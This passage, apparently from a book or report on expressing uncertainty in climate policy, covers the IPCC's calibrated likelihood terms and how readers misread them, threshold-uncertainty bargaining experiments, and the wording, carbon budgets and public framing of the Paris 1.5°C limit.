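- If they understand the process poorly, they report only the ratings of evidence and agreement.
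- If they know whether the quantity will rise or fall, or roughly how large it is, they add a level of confidence where they can.
- If they can give a range, they state its likelihood when possible and otherwise their confidence in it.
- If they can estimate a probability, they use a likelihood term, provided that their confidence is high or very high.
- If they can work out a full probability distribution, they publish it, including the improbable values at either end.

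They also have to describe in the chapter how they reached the judgement, so that others can trace it.

The 2013 report found that greenhouse gases had "likely" warmed the Earth's surface by between 0.5°C and 1.3°C from 1951 to 2010. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, traced this range to two studies that had each calculated a 90% interval for the greenhouse contribution. The IPCC took the smallest range that contained both intervals. Because the range came from quantitative analysis, the IPCC's procedure called for a likelihood term.

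At face value, two 90% intervals would justify "very likely". The panel chose the weaker term, presumably to allow for errors the statistics leave out, such as mistakes common to both studies' climate models. Mastrandrea and colleagues had warned that experts underestimate this kind of uncertainty. The panel did not state a confidence level, which under the rules means that confidence was high or very high. Only readers who have studied the rules can know this, and even they cannot tell whether the panel would have put the probability at 70% or 89%.

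### What readers made of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how readers understood the terms. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and gave a best estimate of the probability the IPCC intended, along with the lowest and highest values it might have meant.

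The volunteers saw the sentences in one of four forms. A control group saw only the words. A second group could open the IPCC's conversion table at any time by clicking a button. A third saw the official range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

Excluding "more likely than not", only 6% of the control group's ranges fell wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 13.5% for people who could open the table. A quarter of those who saw no numbers in the text took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median answer was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

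Readers generally underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Random mistakes may explain part of this. "Very likely" meant a probability above 90%, so anyone who misread it could only guess too low, and such mistakes pull the average towards 50%. Medians are less sensitive to them but also moved towards 50%. Awkward wording is another possible cause, because Budescu and colleagues had rewritten some sentences to get enough low-probability terms. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

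Printing the numbers in the text brought readers' estimates closer to the IPCC's definitions. The share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" dropped from 33% to 17%, still above the official maximum of 10%, and the median for "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%. People who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges, so they were paying attention to the numbers.

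Budescu and a larger team then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises them. Almost 11,000 people gave valid answers about eight sentences. One condition followed the IPCC's practice of using likelihood terms in the text and listing their numerical ranges in a separate table, and the other put the range beside each term.

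| Term | Answers matching the IPCC's range, words in the text | Answers matching, words and numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Most people took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Mother Jones reported in *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) that the average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%.

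In every sample, readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC defined them, but the size of this shift can differ between countries. *Lost in translation*, which compared British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more.

Even when the correct range was in the sentence, 60% of answers were still wrong. Budescu suggested to Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that some people could not keep their own views about the climate out of their answers. The test was also so strict that it counted an answer of 88% for "very likely" as wrong, just like an answer of 40%, although a reader who answered 88% had understood the sentence well enough for most purposes.

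A similar experiment with the American intelligence scale had a better result. When the text gave the ranges in brackets, an option Kent's poets had not considered, an average of 66% of readings matched the official scale, compared with 32% when readers had no guide. Neither a table that opened in a new window nor a pop-up note improved substantially on having no guide, so Kent's poets were right that readers would not use a glossary.

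### Whether to change the scale

Budescu wanted the IPCC to print the numerical range every time it used a likelihood term and to move the boundaries closer to ordinary usage. His team used Americans' answers to find the boundaries that best fit the public's understanding, then tested them on British and Australian readers. About 40% of readings matched the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He also wanted bands that did not overlap, and authors to be free to print a narrower range within a band when the evidence allowed it.

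Printing the numbers is easy, but moving the boundaries can make reports from different years harder to compare. If "very likely" started at a lower probability than before, a finding could move from "likely" to "very likely" with no new evidence, and readers might think scientists had become more certain.

Two Indian IPCC authors disagreed about the 2014 results when Verma and colleagues asked them. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider them carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change the existing terms, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the terms. Nobody on Kent's board objected to "serious possibility" either, because each member thought he knew what it meant.

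### What rounding costs

The experiments measured what information readers lose when authors use likelihood terms. Authors also lose information when they round a more exact estimate to fit a band. Defenders of vague language often say that this rounding loses nothing of value, because the extra detail is arbitrary in subjects such as foreign policy.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities are informative, using 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts into bands that correspond to common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The finer distinctions were therefore informative, and Kent had probably been too quick to give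 up on them.

Replacing a number with a likelihood term can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 100 events, and five of them occur. A common scoring method squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), which gives her an average penalty of 0.048. If she may only say "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense (0–33%), and her reader takes the middle of that range, the forecast becomes 16.5% and the penalty rises to 0.061, an increase of more than a quarter.

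This evidence applies only partly to catastrophes. The tournament's organisers could check the answers, but nobody can do that for a disaster that may never happen. The scoring rule also barely penalises mistakes about very small probabilities. Rounding a 1 in 10,000 chance up to 1 in 200, the middle of the IPCC's lowest band, overstates it fifty times but adds only about 0.00002 to the penalty. A mistake of that size could determine whether a regulator licenses a reactor.

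### Two scales, and sometimes two meanings

Even people who know both scales can mix them up. Dethier noted that many researchers have documented confusion about the terms, both among the scientists who write the reports and among those who use them. The 2013 report, for example, described climate sensitivity as "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C with high confidence, "extremely unlikely" to be below 1°C with high confidence, and "very unlikely" to be above 6°C with medium confidence. The last judgment puts the chance at no more than 10% and rates the evidence for that figure as only moderately good. A hurried reader could easily mistake "medium confidence" for a probability.

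Merging the scales would remove the confusion but would also lose some information that policymakers need. A government might act at once on a well-supported 10% chance of disaster, but pay for more research if the evidence for the 10% is poor.

Dethier also found that "likely" can describe different kinds of probability. The greenhouse finding rests on classical statistics, in which a 90% interval comes from a method that captures the true value nine times out of ten in the long run. The figures for climate sensitivity come from Bayesian statistics, in which researchers update a prior estimate with evidence to get a probability for the value itself. For human-caused warming in recent decades, the IPCC combined studies of both types into one "likely" range. Dethier suggested reading the terms more modestly, as scores for how well a claim fits the evidence by the best method available. That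 reading makes the practice defensible, but such scores are harder to use in deciding how much risk to take.

A calibrated term also does not define the event it describes. One sentence in the 2009 experiment described a "large abrupt transition" in Atlantic currents this century as "very unlikely". The probability and the period are clear, but "large" is undefined, as it was in the American regulators' "large release" of radioactivity. Budescu and colleagues pointed out that readers who disagree about such a sentence may be disagreeing about what the event is. They advised authors to define events as precisely as possible and to use probability terms mainly for unambiguous events.

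### Bargaining over the terms

Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report sentence by sentence and can contest its wording. *Uncertainty* describes the meeting in July and August 2021 at which they approved the summary on physical science. The Saudi delegation repeatedly asked for calibrated terms and numbers, and regularly urged deleting sentences if the authors could not supply them. It also objected to calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal". Delegates compromised by replacing "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land, and the authors kept "unequivocal". The German delegation pushed the other way, asking why a sentence about land warming faster than the ocean said "virtually certain" instead of stating a fact. The authors explained that natural variation can temporarily mask the difference.

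In another exchange, the Saudi delegate argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" and not "very likely". The 50% was a share of the warming, not a probability. The delegate may have confused the two or only pretended to, but either was possible because the scale defined its terms with percentages.

Defining the words makes it no easier for a delegation to weaken a finding, though the chapter presents these examples as a cynical use of precision to slow the meeting down and raise doubts. With a published scale and a written account of the evidence, the authors can explain why they refuse a change. In these examples they agreed to small changes of wording but kept every finding.

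### Improbable but severe outcomes

A more serious complaint is that the system favours what scientists can quantify over what would do the most harm. In their 2007 report, IPCC authors stated that their sea-level projections left out rapid ice flow from the polar ice sheets because they could not assess it well. Sea walls built for the middle of the projected range could therefore have been far too low. Mastrandrea and colleagues responded in 2010 by encouraging authors to describe the extremes, in words if they had no numbers. They also allowed authors to report low-confidence findings of major concern, provided the authors explained why.

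The likelihood scale is coarse for describing the risk of catastrophes. Everything below 1% is "exceptionally unlikely", so the same term covers a 1 in 200 chance and the 1 in 10,000 chance that British nuclear regulators treat as the limit of what is acceptable. Proposals to use these terms for AI have the same problem.

The Budescu experiments suggest that people overestimate the probability of "very unlikely" events, which should make them more worried about improbable disasters. Later work suggests that the word "unlikely" can instead make them less worried. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 people, that compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "there is a small possibility", which people took to mean nearly the same probability.

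In one of these experiments, 481 British residents took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance on average, and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. But 97% of those who read that a flood was "unlikely" completed the sentence with a reason it would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read that there was "a small possibility" of one. Nearly half thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When asked to name an "unlikely" rise in sea level, 60% picked a value that none of the climate models on the graph they were shown had produced.

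Another experiment attributed forecasts about 3°C of warming to the IPCC. Participants estimated that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree that this warming was "unlikely", 59 that there was "a small probability" of it, and 62 that its probability was 10–33%. The wording did not affect how concerned they were, although the positive phrase did raise concern in the next experiment. These experiments tested reactions to isolated sentences, but Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". Kent had noticed the same problem in 1964, warning that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" would sound more dismissive than the writer intended.

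A writer can avoid the dismissive effect by saying "a small probability" and most of the misreading by adding the number. The IPCC has not adopted either change as a general rule. In September 2025, with the seventh assessment under way, *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) still described the existing guidance note as the basis for authors' judgements. The panel was planning a workshop on its assessment methods, but the announced focus was whether authors should use AI to work through the scientific literature.

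## Experiments on bargaining with a known or an unknown threshold, 2008 to 2025

After Cancún almost every government had accepted the two-degree target, so nobody could compare countries that had a limit with similar countries that did not. Researchers can make this kind of comparison in a laboratory by telling some groups exactly how much they must pay to prevent a disaster and leaving other groups to guess.

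### Paying into a common pot

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which groups of six students played for real money. Each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds they chose, without talking, to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot. If the pot reached €120 by the end, everyone kept their remaining money. If not, each player had a 90% chance of losing it.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player has a 10% chance of keeping €40, for an expected €4. Even so, only half of the ten groups reached the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reran this version of the game, notes that the original experiment also had versions with a 50% or 10% chance of loss, and that most groups missed the target. Failure is easier to understand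 in those versions. If nobody pays, each player can expect €20 when the chance of loss is 50%, the same as if everyone pays a fair share, and €36 when it is 10%.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blamed the failures in the 90% version mainly on the rule against talking. He imagined the six players, each free to make one payment of any size, signing a treaty to pay €20 each. If one withdraws, the other five can cut their total to €84, knowing that the sixth does no worse by paying the missing €36 than by risking everything. The player who withdrew ends up with €4 instead of €20, and the others with €23.20 each, so nobody has a reason to withdraw. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". His treaty assumes that the remaining five would react quickly and in full agreement, and that the sixth would calmly pay €36 to keep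 €4.

### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then tested what happens when players can negotiate but don't know everything about the disaster. Groups of ten students bought poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, to represent the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would finish the game owing money.

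Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them. The game had four versions:

- The players knew both the threshold, which was 150 chips, and the loss.
- They knew the threshold but not how large the loss would be.
- They knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips with equal probability.
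- They knew neither.

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no real difference. Barrett and Dannenberg ran the game again for a 2014 study. According to a later review of both experiments, the average probability of avoiding the disaster was 85% when players knew the threshold and about zero when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200.

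Uncertainty about the loss matters little because a player can replace the unknown loss with its average. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, someone who neither avoids nor seeks risk will treat it as €15. Averaging does not work for the threshold, because the players need to know which chip will bring the total up to it.

### Why the width of the window matters

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine players have bought 15 each. The tenth player can reach the threshold by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6. She gets back €0.75 for those 15 chips and avoids losing €15, so she is €9.75 better off than if she buys none. Every other player is in the same position, so everyone buying 15 chips is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

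Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium. If the other nine buy no chips, the tenth can't reach 150 with her 20, so any she buys are wasted. The group has to settle on the better of the two equilibria, a problem economists call a coordination game. Talking helps, because each player wants to pay if she expects the others to.

Knowing the threshold does not always lead players to prevent the disaster. With the same prices but a loss of €4, a player who bought nothing would save €5.25 and lose €4, so she would let the disaster happen. The group would still gain from preventing any loss above €2.50 per player.

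Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a window *w* chips wide. Once the group's total is inside the window, one more chip lowers the probability of disaster by 1/*w*. If the disaster costs each player *X*, that chip is worth *X*/*w* to the person who buys it. An expensive chip costs her €1 and returns €0.05, so a self-interested player buys it only if

*X*/*w* ≥ €0.95.

With *X* at €15, the window can be at most 15.8 chips wide. When the threshold is between 100 and 200, *w* is 100 and an extra chip is worth only €0.15 to its buyer. A cheap chip costs €0.10, but all 100 cheap chips together bring the group only to the bottom of the window, where disaster is still certain, so each player does better by keeping even the €0.10.

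For the group, however, buying chips is worthwhile, because each chip protects all ten players. Inside the 100-chip window, one more chip costs €1, reduces the group's expected loss by €1.50 and pays out another €0.50. If all ten players bought every chip they could, each would spend €11, get €10 back and be certain of avoiding the disaster. Each would be €14 better off than if nobody bought anything. But a player who expects the other nine to do this can come out €8 ahead on average by not buying her ten expensive chips, since this raises the probability of disaster by only ten percentage points. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by holding back whatever the others do, but all are worse off when everyone holds back.

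### Narrowing the window step by step

The calculation predicts a sudden change in behaviour when the window is about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg. They ran five versions of the experiment, each with ten groups of ten students, and the threshold averaged 150 in every version.

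| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | decisive at 150, otherwise nothing | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | none for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

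Behaviour changed where the theory predicted it would. Widening the window from 10 chips to 20 turned partial success into complete failure, although the average threshold was the same and the extra uncertainty looks trivial. The first two rows did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but with only ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The theory was less accurate about how much people would pay. It predicted nobody would buy chips when the window was wide, but players in all three of those versions bought some, perhaps because the first ten were cheap. In the 100–200 version, most players bought either none or exactly ten. People often pay more in such games than self-interest predicts, so the total failure in the last three rows shows that players bought far too few chips, not that they were purely selfish.

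Players told the researchers that they used pledges mainly to signal what they meant to buy when the window was narrow, but mainly to encourage others to buy when it was wide. With a wide window, a high pledge was a poor guide to what a player would do.

According to Climate Central, Barrett thought that countries would have an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the real climate threshold fell almost to zero, and that this could never happen. In the formula, however, the widest window that still supports cooperation grows in proportion to the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the window would be about 158 chips wide. How much uncertainty governments could tolerate therefore depends on what each expects to lose and what its own cuts would cost, and the experiments measured neither.

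In these games, the range of possible thresholds had a definite upper limit, and a group that reached it was safe. The real problem may also be harder because scientists' uncertainty about the climate more often tails off gradually, so no realistic amount of effort brings the probability of disaster to exactly zero. Barrett calculated that cooperation normally collapses in that case too, whether very distant thresholds are extremely unlikely or only fairly unlikely.

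### When nobody knows the odds

Players in the 100–200 game knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but for many real dangers nobody knows how likely each threshold is. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) again gave six players €40 each and ten rounds of payments. This time a group that fell short was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money, and players could propose a group target before the first and sixth rounds.

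In one version the threshold was €120. In a second, a ball drawn from a bag at the end set the threshold at one of 13 equally likely amounts from €0 to €240. In the third, a student in another room had distributed the balls among the 13 amounts however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for, so neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds.

| Version | Average first proposal for the group | Average amount paid by the group | Range across groups |
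|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | €121.8 | €121.2 | €120–126 |
| Unknown threshold, known odds | €124.1 | €101.4 | €58–122 |
| Unknown threshold, unknown odds | €122.9 | €83.0 | €26–118 |

All ten groups that knew the threshold reached it, and seven paid exactly €120. This fits the expectation that people will do just enough to stay within a limit, and seldom much more. If the threshold had been €120 in the other versions, two of the ten groups that knew the odds would have reached it, and none of the groups that didn't know the odds would have.

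The first payments mattered much more when the threshold was unknown. The group that paid least in the experiment, €26 in total, paid only €6 in the first round, while the group that paid most under unknown odds paid €14 in the first round and €118 in total. In the version with unknown odds, 40% of players said afterwards that they had paid less than they planned because the others had paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold. Players seem to have trusted each other only after seeing actual payments, since proposals cost nothing to make.

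Paying less was partly sensible when the threshold was unknown, which weakens the usual summary that uncertainty ruins cooperation. The threshold could be anywhere up to €240, and reaching the top would have taken everyone's money and left nothing to protect. A total of €100 maximised the group's expected earnings, though it gave only a 46% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups facing known odds paid almost exactly that amount on average, whereas purely self-interested players would have stopped at €40 or less. The additional harm from unknown odds is also uncertain. Groups that didn't know the odds paid about €18 less on average than groups that did, but a direct comparison that allowed for their first proposals and first-round payments found no statistically significant difference.

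Other experiments have found that uncertainty can help. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the same work, cites studies in which moderate uncertainty raised contributions, and others in which uncertainty helped when the average threshold was high or the prize was valuable. A player who would otherwise stop at the expected threshold may pay extra as insurance if the stakes are high enough. These results are consistent with the formula, in which both the size of the loss and the width of the window matter.

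### Replications and limits

The most recent test, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), had 240 participants at an Australian university. It criticised the 2014 chip game for having only one round of buying, so players could not see whether others kept their word, and for holding the uncertainty fixed, although scientists may learn more as a threshold approaches. The new experiment had ten rounds. One version had a known threshold of $120. In the others, the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240, and some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed.

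| What players knew | Average paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.4 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109.4 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124.2 | 61% |

An unknown threshold did some harm, but much less than in the one-round game, where the chance of success had fallen to about zero. The narrow warning clearly raised payments, but its effect on the chance of avoiding disaster was not statistically significant, which Hurlstone and colleagues attributed to the small number of groups. They had also tested the groups with a known threshold last instead of assigning players to them at random, though they found no sign that those players were different.

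Groups that received the narrow warning could have made themselves safe by paying $132, or $22 each, but only two of the ten did. Most of the others aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. Giving people a range may therefore lead them to treat its midpoint as the limit, even when reaching the upper end costs only $2 more each.

Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual damage. In a further experiment, Milinski's team found that an extra target halfway through the game modestly improved the chances of reaching the final target.

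Players who know the threshold must still settle who should pay. When the researchers who reran Milinski's game gave players different starting sums, between €20 and €60, the burden fell unfairly, as their title indicates. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that poorer players contributed disproportionately to a known target. Talking can help. In one experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, a computer made three players pay the maximum in the first three rounds and three pay nothing. The second group went on paying much less unless the players could exchange pledges. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that messages about mood and prospects also improved results, although committed free riders ignored them.

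The players in all these experiments were volunteers recruited at universities, who could lose a few euros within an hour. Those in the unknown-odds experiment earned €15.20 on average. Governments face losses spread over decades, differ greatly in wealth and answer to voters or party officials. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, pointed out that earlier experiments had ignored this last difference, and let groups elect and dismiss the people who played for them. The voters tended to prefer representatives who pushed other groups into paying. The experiments are most useful for showing how incentives change when only the uncertainty changes, but we can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be in a treaty negotiation.

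### Uncertain nature and vague texts

None of these experiments tested vague wording, so their results don't show that "dangerous" was a bad word to put in a treaty. In the 100–200 game the rules were precise, and every player knew how the threshold would be drawn and what would happen if the group missed it. They did not know where the threshold would fall, because that depended on a spinning wheel, which stood in for nature.

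Vague wording causes a different problem. If ten players promise to buy "enough" chips, someone who buys five can claim to have kept the promise, and the others can't tell in advance whether she will buy five or 15. An agreed number removes this uncertainty because everyone can see what the group has promised and how far it has fallen short. But agreeing on a number doesn't reveal where the real threshold is. Governments learned nothing new about the temperature at which an ice sheet would collapse when they adopted a two-degree warming limit, and a red line for AI would not reveal which capability leads to disaster.

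In these experiments, groups that did not know the threshold agreed on a target but then paid less than that amount. Groups in the unknown-odds study proposed about the same target, a little over €120, in all three versions, but they paid that much only when it was the real threshold. In the Australian experiment, players knew that the average of their proposals would become the group's official target, yet those who faced the full range throughout pledged less than the target and paid less than they had pledged. Agreeing on a target probably does help when the threshold is known. Only half of Milinski's groups succeeded without talking. Among groups that knew the threshold and could make proposals, eight of ten succeeded in the 2014 chip game, nine of ten in the Australian experiment and all ten in the unknown-odds study, although these games also differed from Milinski's in other ways.

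Negotiators might get some of the benefit of a known threshold if everyone believed that the agreed number was a threshold, even if it wasn't. A government that thought catastrophe began at exactly two degrees would have the same reason to contribute its share as a player who knows that the threshold is 150 chips. The misreading that Knutti and colleagues complained about could therefore help cooperation for a time. But cooperation would then depend on a belief that scientists openly reject, and the belief would probably not survive if the world passed the limit without an obvious disaster.

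Research can narrow the range in which the threshold might lie, but perhaps not far enough or soon enough. The parties can also create the missing incentive themselves by penalizing anyone who falls short of the agreed number. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which Barrett credits with turning a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. A fine could do the same in the 100–200 chip game, where a player whose nine partners buy all their chips gains €8 by refusing the expensive ones. If anyone who bought fewer than 20 chips were fined more than €8, that player would have no reason to refuse, even though the threshold would be just as uncertain.

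## The 1.5°C limit in law, in headlines and as it is passed, 2015 to 2026

In December 2015 governments met in Paris to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The Paris Agreement tightened the shared limit on warming. Its aim is to hold warming "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursue "efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". But it lets each government choose its own emissions pledge and includes no fine or trade penalty for countries that cut too little.

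### How the lower number got into the treaty

The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group whose members include Tuvalu and the Maldives, had been asking for 1.5°C since before the Copenhagen conference. Its members feared that two degrees would put some of their land under water. At Cancún they won the mention of 1.5°C and a review of whether two degrees was strict enough. Scientists and delegates carried out the review between 2013 and 2015. The officials who led the discussions concluded that two degrees was a "defence line" rather than a safe "guardrail", and that less warming would be preferable.

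In Paris, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, gathered rich and poor countries into what he called the High Ambition Coalition. The EU was a member, and the US government joined before the talks ended. Saudi Arabia and some other oil exporters opposed the 1.5°C figure. The final text gave both sides something by using a different verb for each number. Governments are to "hold" warming well below 2°C, but only to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C. The numbers are exact, but the verbs and the phrase "well below" are constructively ambiguous.

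Agreeing to 1.5°C required little of the other governments, since no country's pledge had to be consistent with it. In the decision they adopted alongside the treaty, they acknowledged that existing pledges would lead to annual emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while limiting warming even to 2°C required about 40 billion. American negotiators also obtained a sentence stating that the treaty's article on climate damage provides no basis for "liability or compensation". Governments accepted the 1.5°C limit before they knew much about what meeting it would take, and they asked the IPCC to report on that by 2018.

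### What the wording left open

Negotiators again left "pre-industrial" undefined. The IPCC uses the average for 1850–1900, although the planet had probably warmed by about 0.1°C over the previous century. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026), the latest annual update of the carbon budget, estimates that 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide remained for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 320 billion for 1.6°C. A baseline 0.1°C cooler would therefore reduce the budget for 1.5°C by about 190 billion tonnes, which means it would already be used up.

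The treaty also doesn't specify an averaging period. Forster et al. put human-caused warming at 1.24°C on average for 2016–2025, and at 1.37°C for 2025 alone. At the current rate of 0.27°C per decade, the single-year figure would reach 1.5°C around 2030 and the ten-year average about five years later. In 2021 the IPCC dated the crossing to the midpoint of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the limit. Under that rule, measurements can't confirm a crossing until ten years after it happens, when warming would be almost 1.8°C at the current rate.

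As with 2°C, governments did not say how sure they wanted to be of staying below 1.5°C, so the limit is not a risk threshold.

### What better odds cost

The carbon budget shrinks as the required chance of staying below 1.5°C rises. To calculate the budget, scientists start with the warming still allowed and subtract the warming they expect from pollutants other than carbon dioxide. They divide the remainder by the warming that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes, then deduct recent emissions.

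Forster et al. started from the 1.24°C average and allowed 0.10°C for other pollutants, which left 0.16°C below the 1.5°C limit. Their central estimate is that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45°C, so 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes. They then deducted about 220 billion tonnes, nearly all of it carbon dioxide that people had emitted since the middle of the ten-year period. That leaves about 140 billion tonnes, close to the published 130 billion.

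The probability comes from uncertainty about the estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. A government that wants a 67% chance of staying within the limit has to allow for the possibility that the climate is more sensitive. The published budget for those odds implies about 0.53°C.

| Budget for 1.5°C, in billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 50% chance | 67% chance | Cost of the better odds |
|---|---|---|---|
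| IPCC (2021), from the start of 2020 | 500 | 400 | 100 (20%) |
| Forster et al., from the start of 2026 | 130 | 80 | 50 (38%) |

The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the 2021 budgets would have lasted about 12 years for an even chance and nine and a half years for a two-in-three chance. The 2026 budgets would last about three years and just under two years, respectively.

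Choosing better odds now reduces the budget by a larger share because the deduction for recent emissions is the same whatever odds a government chooses. Before that deduction, the two latest budgets are about 350 and 300 billion tonnes, a difference of a seventh. For two degrees, which is further away, moving from a 50% to a 67% chance still reduces the budget by only 18%. So the probability that negotiators left out in 2015 has mattered more each year as the limit has come closer. The 1.5°C budget for an 83% chance was 30 billion tonnes, which the world used up around September 2026.

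These percentages cover only uncertainty about how the Earth immediately responds to carbon dioxide. Larger or smaller cuts in methane and other pollutants could change the budget by about 200 billion tonnes either way, which is more than the amount left for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

Public statements of the remaining carbon budget tend to leave out the probability attached to it. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the budget at 150 billion tonnes and described it as the amount that "can be emitted before warming reaches 1.5°C". A reader would think there was a single such amount.

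### "Twelve years"

The IPCC published its report on 1.5°C in October 2018. It wrote that warming was "likely" to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The IPCC also examined emissions pathways that either had at least a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, or went no higher than 1.6°C and returned to 1.5°C by 2100. In these pathways, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero, where removals balance remaining emissions, around 2050.

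The IPCC's 2018 special report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, describes harm that increases with warming and does not name a date when catastrophe begins. It projects that coral reefs will decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C.

On the day of publication the Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". The Guardian had counted the years to 2030 and turned a milestone on the way to a temperature limit into a deadline for averting disaster. In January 2019 Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that people were less than 12 years from being unable to undo their mistakes. The same month the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said she had not meant this literally.

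Myles Allen, one of the IPCC report's authors, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. He wrote that bad things were already happening and that every half a degree mattered. Shinichiro Asayama and four co-authors went further in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019) and argued that the IPCC should openly challenge the deadline. They worried that if 2030 passed without a visible collapse, people would decide that scientists had raised a false alarm. Others might despair and decide it was too late to act. A sense of emergency could also make drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, look justified.

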